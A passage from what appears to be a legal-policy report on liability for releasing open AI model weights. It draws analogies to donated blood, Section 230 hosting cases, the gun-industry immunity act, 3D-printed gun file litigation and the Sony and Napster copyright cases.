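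The history of donated blood, however, suggests that protecting a useful activity from liability can weaken suppliers' incentive to make it safer. Nearly every state protects suppliers of donated blood from strict liability but lets patients sue for negligence. Courts feared that strict liability for undetectable infections would bankrupt an essential service. Yet a cheap way to eliminate hepatitis B from plasma, developed in the late 1960s, was not in common use until the early 1980s. One scholar Choi cites argues that the protective laws slowed the adoption of safer techniques, though they weren't the only possible cause.

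Choi generally favours holding people who donate code liable for ordinary negligence. Lawmakers who think there is too little free code could instead adopt the more lenient rule for donated food, under which donors are liable only for gross negligence. In the teenager's case, a company that ran some tests but missed an obvious weakness might be liable for ordinary negligence but not under the food rule. A company that ran no tests could be liable under both.

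The analogy fits the teenager better than the patients, because bad food and infected blood injure the people who receive them. Neither donor has to worry that a criminal will use the gift to harm someone else. Choi's history shows that generosity is no defence to carelessness, but it leaves open how much care a donor owes to the victims of someone else's crime. Many large releasers are also businesses with commercial reasons for their gifts, which further weakens their claim to a charity's protection.

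Choi would make an exception for research, in the form of a safe harbour. Scientists often publish code so that others can check their results, and the US Constitution protects some code as speech. The safe harbour would cover code that researchers share on separate academic sites, with access limited to qualified researchers where safety matters most. Code that anyone can readily run outside that setting would not qualify. A university could share weights with other laboratories under this rule, but would lose the protection if it put them on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

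### The sites that host the copies

Choi would also impose duties on "code banks", the sites that store and distribute donated code. Like a blood bank, such a site handles donations from many people and can check them with less effort than each recipient could. Reasonable care might include verifying contributors' identities, scanning for security flaws and removing harmful files. He would expect more of a large commercial site than of a volunteer.

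He argues for identity checks by citing an attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in almost every Linux installation. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the tool's only maintainer, then took over the project and hid a back door in a February 2024 update. A programmer happened to notice it before it spread widely. An identity check might have discouraged the attacker or made them easier to find, though a spy agency could supply false documents.

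A few accounts and hosts supply many of the stripped models, so the code-bank rule could apply to much of what people use. The patients could argue that Hugging Face should have checked who the hobbyist was or removed his copy once it learned what the copy could do.

Federal law probably blocks that claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), a man bought a gun through a classified-advertising site and used it to kill his wife and two other women. The wife's daughter alleged that the site's design helped buyers avoid background checks. Wisconsin's highest court held that Section 230 barred her claim because the claim depended on advertisements other people had posted. Hugging Face would make the same argument about models that other people upload.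 Congress might have to amend the law before courts could enforce most of the duties Choi proposes.

The patients could reply that weights are a working tool rather than information. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a claim over an outside seller's laptop battery that exploded, because the claim rested on Amazon's own part in the sale. But Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it, which is much more than a site does when it only stores a file and lets people download it.

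Hosts that do more have less protection. If a site runs a stripped model on its own computers and sells the answers, it is also a deployer, and a victim can argue that it helped to create the harmful content. It is less clear whether a site loses protection by selecting and promoting particular models. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendations to a child, but other courts have read the law's protection more broadly. A victim could more easily use *Anderson* against Ollama, which offers some uncensored models by default, than against a site that treats every upload alike.

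Section 230 does not protect the company that released the weights, because the company created them. It also does not protect hosts from copyright claims. If weights turn out to be protected by copyright, a host will have a stronger legal reason to remove a copy stripped of its safeguards when the company complains of infringement than when a hospital warns that criminals are using it.

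## Gun makers' immunity from suits over criminal misuse

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over gun crime, much as Section 230 protects websites from suits over what other people post. Before the Act, gun makers were in roughly the same position as companies that release model weights are now. Their product was legal, strangers committed the crimes, and courts had to decide from general principles whether the makers should pay damages.

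### The lawsuits that led to the Act

In the 1990s some shooting victims sued gun manufacturers, since the shooters could rarely pay. Cities began suing in 1998, starting with New Orleans and Chicago, to recover what gun violence cost them. Some suits alleged that guns lacked basic safety features, and others alleged that manufacturers oversupplied dealers who sold to criminals.

One of the most influential cases began in January 1995, when relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a federal court in New York. Stephen Fox, whose friend had shot him and left him permanently disabled, later joined the suit. Nobody found the gun, which the friend had apparently bought from the trunk of a car. The plaintiffs argued that manufacturers oversupplied states with weak gun laws, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in New York. They wanted manufacturers to supply only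 established shops, train salespeople to spot suspicious buyers and limit bulk purchases.

The jury found 15 manufacturers negligent and held three of them liable to Fox and his mother. It put the family's loss at $4 million. Because nobody knew who had made the gun, each of the three owed a percentage of that sum equal to its share of the national handgun market: $9,000 for American Arms, $241,000 for Beretta and $272,000 for Taurus. The family would have received $522,000, or 13% of its loss.

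In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals held that gun manufacturers owed Fox, whose friend had shot him, no duty of care in how they marketed their guns. The court reasoned that thousands of victims a year could have brought the same claim, and that a distributor, a shop and often several later owners or a thief stood between a manufacturer and a shooting. The plaintiffs also had no evidence that different marketing would have kept the gun from Fox's friend, and the precautions they proposed would have cut off many honest dealers.

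The court left open the possibility that a manufacturer has a duty to stop selling to a distributor if it knows that the distributor regularly supplies traffickers. Federal figures for 1998 showed that 1.2% of dealers had sold 57% of the crime guns that investigators traced to current dealers, though those dealers might simply have sold a lot of guns.

The judges also refused to divide liability by market share, which California had allowed in *Sindell* for the makers of interchangeable pills, because guns differ and the manufacturers sold them in different ways. The court thought that even if the manufacturers had owed a duty, they should pay only for the extra risk that careless marketing had created. The trial judge had put that risk at 33%, which would have cut the family's $522,000 award to about $172,000.

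Most courts that had considered such claims agreed that manufacturers owed no duty. In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's suit, which treated the gun trade as a public nuisance, a wrong against the community. Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, approves of that decision and notes the court's fear that the theory would cover an "endless list" of ordinary manufacturers and shops. But a few courts let cities' suits proceed, and defendants have to pay their lawyers even when they win.

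State legislatures began to block suits against gun makers. A law review note, *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001), describes a Georgia law, backed by the National Rifle Association, that barred the state's cities from suing and put at risk a suit Atlanta had already filed. Congress then passed a similar law for the whole country.

### Who the Act protects, and from what

The Act protects federally licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers, as well as ammunition sellers and trade associations (*Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms*, United States Code, 2022). It covers guns, ammunition and their component parts. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the Act does not cover magazines, according to a report on a gun-rights website (Knighton, *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*, 2026).

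The Act bars any "qualified civil liability action", which means any civil or administrative case in which a private person or a government seeks money, a court order or another remedy for harm resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. The bar applies in state and federal courts, and Congress also ordered judges to dismiss such cases that were already pending. A case that meets this definition can go ahead only under one of six exceptions.

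| Exception | Whom it allows people to sue | What the plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal transfer | Someone convicted of supplying a gun for a violent or drug crime | Direct harm from that crime |
| Negligent entrustment or negligence per se | Sellers | A sale to someone the seller should have known was dangerous, or a breach of a safety law |
| Violation of a gun-sales law | Manufacturers and sellers | A knowing violation that helped cause the harm |
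| Contract or warranty | Manufacturers and sellers | A broken promise connected with the purchase |
| Defect | Manufacturers and sellers | An injury directly from a defect, unless someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime |
| Federal enforcement | Manufacturers and sellers | A case brought by the US Attorney General under federal gun laws |

The exceptions to the immunity do not include ordinary negligence. Alaska's highest court dismissed a simple negligence claim for that reason in 2013. A similar immunity for companies that release model weights would therefore remove the claim they have most reason to fear.

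Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. The idea goes back to an 1816 English case in which a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun and she shot the plaintiff's son. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers from a gun-control group, gives a modern example. In 2012 a mother phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's highest court let the mother's claim continue.

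This exception depends on what the seller knew, or should have known, about a particular buyer. A company that posts weights publicly usually knows nothing about the people who download them. Even if a gang member had emailed the company his plans, it could not have refused him the file without withdrawing it from everyone.

The negligence per se exception to immunity treats a seller's breach of certain safety laws as carelessness in itself. The victim does not have to prove that the seller broke the law knowingly. The exception does not cover manufacturers, and states disagree about which laws count.

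The Act's exception for defects does not cover deliberate criminal shootings. Enrique Chavez, a Los Angeles police officer, lost the use of his legs when his three-year-old son fired the Glock that Chavez had left under his car seat. Chavez argued that a manual safety or a heavier trigger would have prevented the accident. A California appeals court let the case continue, and Glock settled. If a carjacker had deliberately shot Chavez with the same gun, the Act would have treated the carjacker as the only legal cause of the injury, even if a safer design would have prevented the shooting.

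Under an AI law with the same wording, the hospital patients could not use the defect exception, because the gang attacked the hospital on purpose. The teenager's parents would not need an exception, because nobody committed a crime with the model.

### When a company breaks a gun-sales law

The exception for violations of gun-sales laws is the most powerful. Most courts that have considered the question let all of a victim's claims proceed, including negligence claims, once one of them meets this exception. The violation must be knowing, but a company cannot always protect itself by choosing not to find out. In a 2025 Maine case, a sixteen-year-old had bought a kit for a "ghost gun", a home-assembled gun with no serial number, from a website that never asked his age. The judge let the claim continue on the theory that the seller had deliberately avoided learning that minors were buying from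 it.

The families of nine people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on the same exception. In December 2012 Adam Lanza killed twenty children and six staff members there with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought from a gun shop. The families sued the manufacturer, Remington, along with the distributor and the shop. Their negligent entrustment claim failed because none of the companies had particular reason to think that its own customer would misuse the rifle.

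In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*, Justice Palmer (2019) also rejected the theory that selling such rifles to civilians made the companies responsible for crimes. But he and the majority of Connecticut's highest court let the families try to prove that Remington had marketed the rifle for illegal, military-style attacks. One advertisement read, "Forces of opposition, bow down." The court held that a state law against unfair trade practices counted as a law on gun sales, even though that law did not mention guns. Other courts have read the exception more narrowly. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that New York's general nuisance law did not count.

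The families settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington had gone bankrupt, so its insurers paid. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the advertisements had influenced Lanza. A similar claim based on advertising would rarely work against Meta or Amazon, which ban criminal uses of their models. It would work better against someone who promotes a copy without safeguards as a hacking tool.

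Mexico tried to use the exception on a much larger scale when it sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they helped dealers sell guns illegally to people who supplied the drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion, in which Justice Elena Kagan explained that a company aids a crime only if it takes part in it and wants it to succeed.

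Kagan contrasted two earlier cases. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, gave him discounts and ignored official warnings. In 2023 it rejected a claim that Twitter and other platforms had aided a terrorist attack, because they treated the terrorist group like their billions of other users. The gun manufacturers were more like Twitter. They sold to distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico did not identify the corrupt dealers or show that the manufacturers knew who they were. Federal law did not require the manufacturers to make serial numbers harder to remove, and failing to do so did not make them accomplices.

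Much of this reasoning comes from the general law on accomplices, so a releaser could use it without any special immunity. The company offers everyone the same download, and it failed to make its safeguards harder to remove, much as the manufacturers failed to do with serial numbers. But the Court did not have to decide whether the gun makers were negligent, because the Act does not allow a claim for negligence alone. In a negligence suit, the hospital patients would have to prove that the releaser took too little care, not that it wanted the gang to succeed.

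Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that plaintiffs might need an earlier ruling that the company had broken the law before they could use the exception. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* points out that plaintiffs usually rely on allegations alone, so his view would end many of their cases if other justices adopted it.

### State laws written to fit the exception

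Since 2021 some states have passed laws on gun sales that victims or officials can use to satisfy the exception. New York's law requires companies to adopt "reasonable controls and procedures" against theft, trafficking and sales to dangerous people. The state's attorney general, city lawyers and people harmed by a violation can sue. In effect, the legislature created much of the duty that the state's highest court had refused to create in *Hamilton*.

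Nine other states had passed similar laws by April 2026, and Virginia's took effect that July. In October Virginia's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, which gave his office its first power to bring such cases, according to *Attorney General Jones Launches Firearms Accountability & Industry Responsibility Unit* (Office of the Attorney General of Virginia, 2026).

Chicago's suit against Glock, brought under one of these laws, resembles a complaint about removable safeguards. The city sued Glock for selling pistols that people can easily convert into illegal machine guns. In September 2025 an Illinois judge let the case continue, reasoning that Glock's sales and marketing had helped cause the harm even though other people made the conversions. The ruling is more favourable to victims than *Robinson*, the New York case about the altered moulding machine. But Chicago had a statute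 written for the gun industry, while the hospital patients would have to persuade a court to reach a similar result under ordinary negligence law.

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, has challenged most of the state laws. In July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld New York's law. One of the judges called the law an attempt to get around the Act and agreed to the result only because an earlier decision bound him. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 15, 2026. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner says this suggests that other states can pass such laws, but concedes that a refusal to hear a case is not an endorsement.

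New Jersey's law is less secure. In September 2026, another federal appeals court ruled that the trade association had the right to challenge it. Turley considers the law invalid and thinks the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. Congress could also intervene. A June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Senator Curtis, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would revise the Act's definitions and order courts to dismiss the pending suits that it bars.

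### Whether immunity changed how gun companies behave

The Act's effect on how careful manufacturers are is hard to isolate. It took effect in every state at once, so researchers cannot compare protected states with unprotected ones, and most courts had already refused to hold manufacturers liable.

The threat of lawsuits had some influence on gun makers before 2005. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson promised the Clinton administration that it would add safety features and supply only dealers who followed a code of conduct, in return for relief from some of the city lawsuits. Gun owners then boycotted the company, which hurt it more than any court had, and no other major manufacturer signed.

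Everytown Law says the Act discouraged lawsuits for nearly two decades. It also complains that many manufacturers still advertise with military imagery, despite the $73 million settlement. It represents plaintiffs, so it has an interest in portraying the industry as reckless. If it is right about the advertising, one large payment, covered by insurance, was not enough to end the practice.

Sellers face a greater risk of liability than gun makers. In 2025 Baltimore won a $62 million verdict against a distributor of ghost-gun kits, and in January 2026 a jury awarded $10.5 million against Walmart, which had sold a gun to an employee who showed obvious signs of mental illness. Some lawsuits have also changed how sellers operate. A seventeen-year-old bought ammunition from the website Luckygunner without proving his age and used it in a 2018 school shooting in Texas. To settle with the survivors,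 Luckygunner agreed in 2023 to keep an age-verification system.

### How far the comparison with open weights holds

Johnswentworth and Erdil used guns to argue for making suppliers pay. A spokesman for the gun industry's trade association argued the opposite in a statement carried by the Miami Herald, saying that suing gun makers over crime was like suing Ford and the brewer Anheuser-Busch over drunk driving. Ng's comparison of AI models to electric motors follows the same reasoning.

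The basic comparison between guns and open-weight models is fair because both are legal, most people use them lawfully, and the worst harm usually follows from a stranger's decision to commit a crime. *Hamilton* therefore supports a releaser's objection to owing a duty to every possible victim.

Distance from the criminal is a weaker defence for a releaser of model weights than for a gun maker. In *Hamilton*, the New York court relied partly on the fact that distributors, shops and thieves stood between the manufacturer and the shooting. A criminal can download weights directly from the releaser's own page on Hugging Face. The court also asked whether the defendants had realistically been able to prevent the harm. A gun maker has to sell guns to stay in business, whereas an AI company can sell access to a model and keep the weights.

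The chain of sale also gives gun victims someone else to sue. Manufacturers must sell through licensed businesses, and dealers must check their customers' backgrounds and can lose their licences for selling illegally. Congress cited this heavy regulation as one reason for the Act. People can download most open weights without any comparable check, and Section 230 probably protects the host. If Congress gave open-weight developers the same immunity without the licensing, the hospital patients could sue only the anonymous hobbyist and the gang.

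Serial numbers help investigators trace a gun from its manufacturer to its first buyer, which is how they found that a few dealers sold most of the traced crime guns. Anyone can see which accounts publish the most models with their safeguards removed, but there is no equivalent way to trace which copies criminals used, because copies of the same weights are identical and a modifier can change them. Even with serial numbers, only one of the guns behind the claims at the *Hamilton* trial was recovered, and the court would not accept market share as a substitute for evidence.

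The potential scale of harm differs too. The United States had 7,402 handgun murders in 1998, nearly all in separate incidents, and an insurer can estimate next year's total from this year's. Even the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival, which killed 61 people, was small compared with the catastrophes that some researchers fear from AI. A gun manufacturer has to make another gun for each new criminal, while a single model release can supply all of them. These differences strengthen the releaser's complaint about unlimited liability, but they also make it more important that the releaser has a reason to be careful before publishing.

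Most importantly, gun makers owe their immunity to a statute. Congress has passed no similar law for those who release model weights, though some bills would create safe harbours for AI developers. The effect of such a law on open release would depend on whom it covered. Consider again the company that earns 100 from a closed service, is liable for half of the 60 in expected harm, and could earn R by publishing the weights instead. Suppose all the harm comes from crime.

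| Immunity for criminal misuse | Closed service keeps | Releaser pays | Company opens if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI developers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Releasers only | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The gun Act protects every licensed manufacturer. An AI law modelled on it would cover closed developers as well, so liability for criminal misuse would no longer give companies a reason to publish their weights or to spend money on preventing crime. An immunity only for developers that publish their weights would leave closed developers liable, but a company with an R of 80 could avoid that liability by opening its model.

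## 3D-printed gun files

Congress wrote the 2005 gun immunity for companies that make guns and licensed dealers that sell them. Someone can print a gun at home without either, using a file whose publisher usually doesn't know him and cannot take it back. Gun files are therefore the closest precedent for publishing a model's weights. American officials have been trying to control gun files since 2013.

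### A release nobody could undo

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun* gives the group's own count of more than 100,000 downloads in two days. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded the files owned a printer or made a gun.

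The State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether arms export rules covered them. People abroad can download anything on a public website, so posting a file might count as exporting it. Wilson complied. Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down* quotes him as saying that removing all the data from public access might be "an impossible standard", but that he would clear his own servers. The ABA Journal noted that people had by then posted copies abroad, where American authorities had no power to remove them.

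Wilson was 25 and probably could not have paid much in damages. But breaking the export rules can mean years in prison, and that threat works even on people without money, although it did not remove existing copies of the gun files.

The department later decided that the export rules covered six of the original files and several newer ones, according to Lawfare. In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2016), upheld the refusal without deciding whether the files were protected speech. It compared what each side stood to lose from a mistaken temporary order. The group could still publish later if it was wrongly stopped, but files wrongly released would stay online "essentially forever", according to the ruling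 as quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016).

That argument supports acting before a release and is much weaker afterwards. It was weak for the Liberator, which had been circulating for three years, and stronger for files the group had not yet posted. In a 2017 opinion, which appears in Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*, some judges on the same court objected that the earlier judges had never assessed the free-speech claim and had accepted a bare assertion about national security. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

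### The settlement and the move to Commerce

In June 2018 the State Department settled, although it had won at every stage of the case. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files worldwide and to pay nearly $40,000 towards the group's legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle at the end of July, and a federal judge blocked the plan the next day. In 2019 he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, because it had neither notified Congress as the law required nor given adequate reasons for changing its position.

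In 2020 the federal government moved export control of most civilian guns from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's rules do not usually cover information that is already freely available, but the department made an exception for gun files, so anyone who wants to post a ready-to-print gun file on the open internet needs a licence. The states sued again and won a temporary order keeping the files under the State Department's stricter rules. In April 2021 a federal appeals court overturned the order, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

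Export law barely covers file sharing between Americans, so restrictions on domestic distribution became mainly a matter for the states.

### When code counts as speech

Gun-file publishers argue that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. They rely on three appeals rulings from around 2000, which Krause (2026) examines at length in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

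Two of the rulings concerned encryption. In the 1990s a professor who wanted to post encryption software online needed an export licence, much as Wilson later did for his files. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals court held that encryption source code, the form that programmers write and read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to explain ideas and check each other's work. The judges left open the status of object code, the form that computers run. They later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger* (2000), another court extended protection to source code in general, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the export rules were constitutional.

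The third ruling, *Corley* (2001), concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can communicate through both source code and object code. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the ban targeted what the program did to a DVD, not any idea it conveyed.

The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both called for intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a government may restrict speech to pursue an important aim unrelated to the ideas expressed, as long as it doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. So a publisher can lose even after persuading a court that his code is speech.

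### The New Jersey case

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents or face civil action under state negligence and public nuisance laws. The company took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on memory cards and USB drives. That November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey a file for printing a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer.

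The company sued, and the parties spent years disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On February 12, 2026, a three-judge appeals panel ruled unanimously for the state. Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever invokes it must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Purely functional code is not covered. A court must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task without expressing anything.

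Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files contained or how anyone used them. The complaint listed types of file and said that all of them had artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing details, but it declined.

The two sides in the gun debate describe the ruling differently. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss largely to technicalities and gaps in the record. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that states can restrict these files. The foundation's account is closer to what the court decided, since a publisher with a fuller complaint could still win. But the law remains in force, and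 the next publisher has the burden of proof.

In their petition to the US Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) argue that appeals courts now disagree about whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but it filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, after the justices requested a response, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The petition was still pending in early December.

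### California's civil penalties

Delaware has had a criminal ban like New Jersey's since 2021. California imposes civil liability instead. Since 2023, state officials have been able to sue anyone who knowingly distributes gun-printing code to unlicensed people in California. A second law, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps, promotes or causes the unlawful manufacture of guns.

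California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued under both laws on February 6, 2026, in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*. They accuse two Florida companies and three men who run them of offering files for more than 150 guns and illegal accessories. State investigators say they downloaded files in San Francisco with a few clicks and made a working handgun from one of them. The defendants can contest these allegations.

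The lawsuit avoids the problems that would defeat many victims. California has to prove distribution, but it does not have to identify anyone who was shot, prove which file a criminal used, or prove that he could not have found a similar one elsewhere. The hospital patients suing over a stripped model would have to prove the equivalent of all three. Recklessness is also easier to prove than the standard Justice Kagan applied to Mexico's case, which requires an accomplice to want the crime to succeed.

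California asks for a penalty of $25,000 from each defendant for each violation of either law. If the court counted each of 150 designs as one violation, the first law alone would cost each defendant $3.75 million. Counting each download as a violation would produce a far higher figure. However large the penalty, defendants can pay only what they have. The complaint also asks for no damages for people hurt by printed guns.

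The federal gun immunity probably does not protect people who publish gun files, most of whom do not belong to any of the groups it covers. It also applies only to lawsuits over harm from a gun, ammunition or a component that has moved between states or countries. A file is not obviously any of those things, and a gun that someone prints and keeps at home may never have crossed a border. A publisher with a federal licence would have a better argument, but a knowing breach of California's law might then fall under the exception for violations of gun-sales laws.

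A law granting AI companies immunity could have a similar gap. If Congress protected companies that offer AI services, its definitions might not cover a company that only publishes weights.

### Whom the law could reach

| Who | What they did | What officials achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Distributed | Published the 2013 pistol files and later designs | It removed the 2013 files, and now refuses unlicensed people in New Jersey |
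| The two Florida companies and their three operators | Allegedly ran the websites and approved the files | California sued them by name |
| Odysee, a video and file-sharing site | Hosted the files | California left it out of the case |
| Other people involved in the Gatalog sites | Unknown | California sued "Does 1 through 100" |
| People who reposted the 2013 files | Put copies on foreign sites | The takedown did not reach their copies |

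California sued one of the three men, John Elik, under his real name, although he published designs as "IvanTheTroll". The complaint credits him and his two colleagues with about 30 of the designs on their websites. Other people made the rest, and the complaint names none of them as defendants.

The defendants were easier to find because they had a business. According to California, they gave the files away but sold merchandise, took donations and earned commissions on equipment, and two of them ran a company selling parts to finish the guns. In the earlier worked example, this income would be R, the money a company makes from other products when it gives its model away. The income gives a publisher a reason to release, but earning it creates company registrations and bank accounts that a plaintiff can find. A hobbyist who posts one stripped model and earns nothing leaves far fewer records.

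Odysee would have had a strong defence under Section 230, because other people supplied the files. The operators would find that defence harder to use. California says they approved every design before publication and that each had designed some himself.

Some officials have targeted companies that supply the equipment. A New York law could require printers to include technology that blocks the printing of gun parts (Associated Press, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, 2026). In October 2026, *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026) reported a lawsuit against Polymaker, which makes plastic for 3D printers, over its marketing links to printed guns. Targeting suppliers resembles Erdil's proposal to put liability on the largest company involved in production. It also burdens products that most customers use for something else. The AI equivalents would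 be chip makers and cloud companies, which are at least as easy to find.

### Whether the files stayed available

Thirteen years after the takedown, anyone who wants printable gun files can find them, and the choice is much wider than in 2013. ArcaMax reported that on the Monday after California filed its complaint, one of the two websites was down but the other still offered downloads.

The measures did change how named publishers behave. Defense Distributed resumed publication in 2020, but it screens visitors and excludes anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. A determined New Jersey resident can look elsewhere, but such obstacles might deter a curious teenager. Nobody has measured how many people they deter.

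California and national figures on ghost guns combine printed guns with guns that people assembled from kits of unfinished parts, so they don't show how many were printed. California police reported 26 ghost guns in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025. Nationally, recoveries of suspected ghost guns rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. California's figures also include some conversion devices, which make a gun fire automatically.

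San Francisco police, who counted printed guns separately, recovered about 40 guns with printed components between 2022 and 2025, while they recovered hundreds of ghost guns in connection with crimes. Some of the 40 may have had only a minor printed part. California describes printed guns as a growing share of the total, which may be right, but the complaint includes no yearly count to support this.

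The files can do harm even though the number is small. California says that the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 was based on a design from the Gatalog Foundation's predecessor. But most people who made untraceable guns seem to have used kits, which were easier, even though free files had been online since 2013.

That may be changing. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats many gun kits as guns, requiring serial numbers and background checks. California argues that this made printing more attractive. In August 2026 a Texas judge found the rule unconstitutional (Law360, *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*). His order protects only Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*,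 2026), but the foundation accepts new members.

The harm from an open-weight model will similarly depend on what else criminals can get. They may ignore a model stripped of its safeguards as long as they can get what they want from a closed one, and switch to the stripped model when the closed model's developer tightens its safeguards.

### How far the comparison with weights holds

Whether weights count as speech is less clear than it is for gun files. Nobody reads a model's weights as text, and most people download them to run the model, which makes them resemble object code used to communicate with a machine. But researchers also publish weights so that other researchers can study them, which looks more like the exchange between cryptographers in *Bernstein*. Krause's test depends on the use that a law restricts, so the same file might be covered when one laboratory sends it to another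 but not when a company offers it to the public as a working tool.

Krause also writes that the First Amendment does not fully protect manufacturers from tort liability when defective code in their products causes damage. This would help the parents whose son harmed himself after talking to a model. The releaser could respond with a 1991 ruling that Krause cites, about people who fell ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, and contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which are technical tools. A language model is hard to classify this way because it is a tool that produces text much like the book's.

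Export rules offer a more direct comparison. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted weights that the developer had published. A company could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing its weights. Commerce dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, so it is unclear whether any would have done this.

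Physical work limits the harm a gun file can cause. Each new gun takes a printer, materials and someone's time, and a careless builder may end up with a weapon that doesn't work. But a person running an AI model stripped of its safeguards on an ordinary laptop can repeat a fraud thousands of times for little more than the cost of electricity.

The cost of creating the original matters more for liability. Cody Wilson was a law student when he led the group that released the Liberator, and volunteers have since designed many better guns. If California shut down every defendant it has named, others could take over the work. A frontier model costs far too much for hobbyists to train. They can strip the safeguards from an old model and improve it somewhat, but they depend on a few well-funded companies for the next one. Those companies have far more to lose than Wilson did, so a judgment that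 came too late to recall one model could still change how they release its successor. An American court would have less influence over the next release from Moonshot or Z.ai, which are based in China.

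## File-sharing and cryptocurrency software

Record companies and film studios faced the problem of untraceable users long before the first 3D-printed gun. Millions of people were copying songs and films at home, so the companies sued the suppliers of the tools. Victims of cryptocurrency fraud have since tried the same approach.

Court decisions about file-sharing and cryptocurrency software mostly concern copyright, sanctions, criminal and securities law, so a court could use them only as analogies in a tort claim against a company that released a model's weights. But the defendants in these cases had all supplied something that strangers misused, and some could not take it back.

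### The video recorder and Napster

In 1976 two film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its owners were taping copyrighted programmes. An appeals court sided with the studios. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that selling a device does not make the seller liable for its buyers' infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners taped programmes to watch later, and the Court considered that use lawful. The Court borrowed its rule about sellers from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary component is not responsible for every buyer who uses it to copy a patented invention.

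Napster, launched in 1999, kept much more control over what its users did. Users copied songs directly from each other's computers, but Napster's servers kept an index of the files that connected users were offering, and every search went through that index. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted evidence that as many as 87% of the files might be copyrighted.

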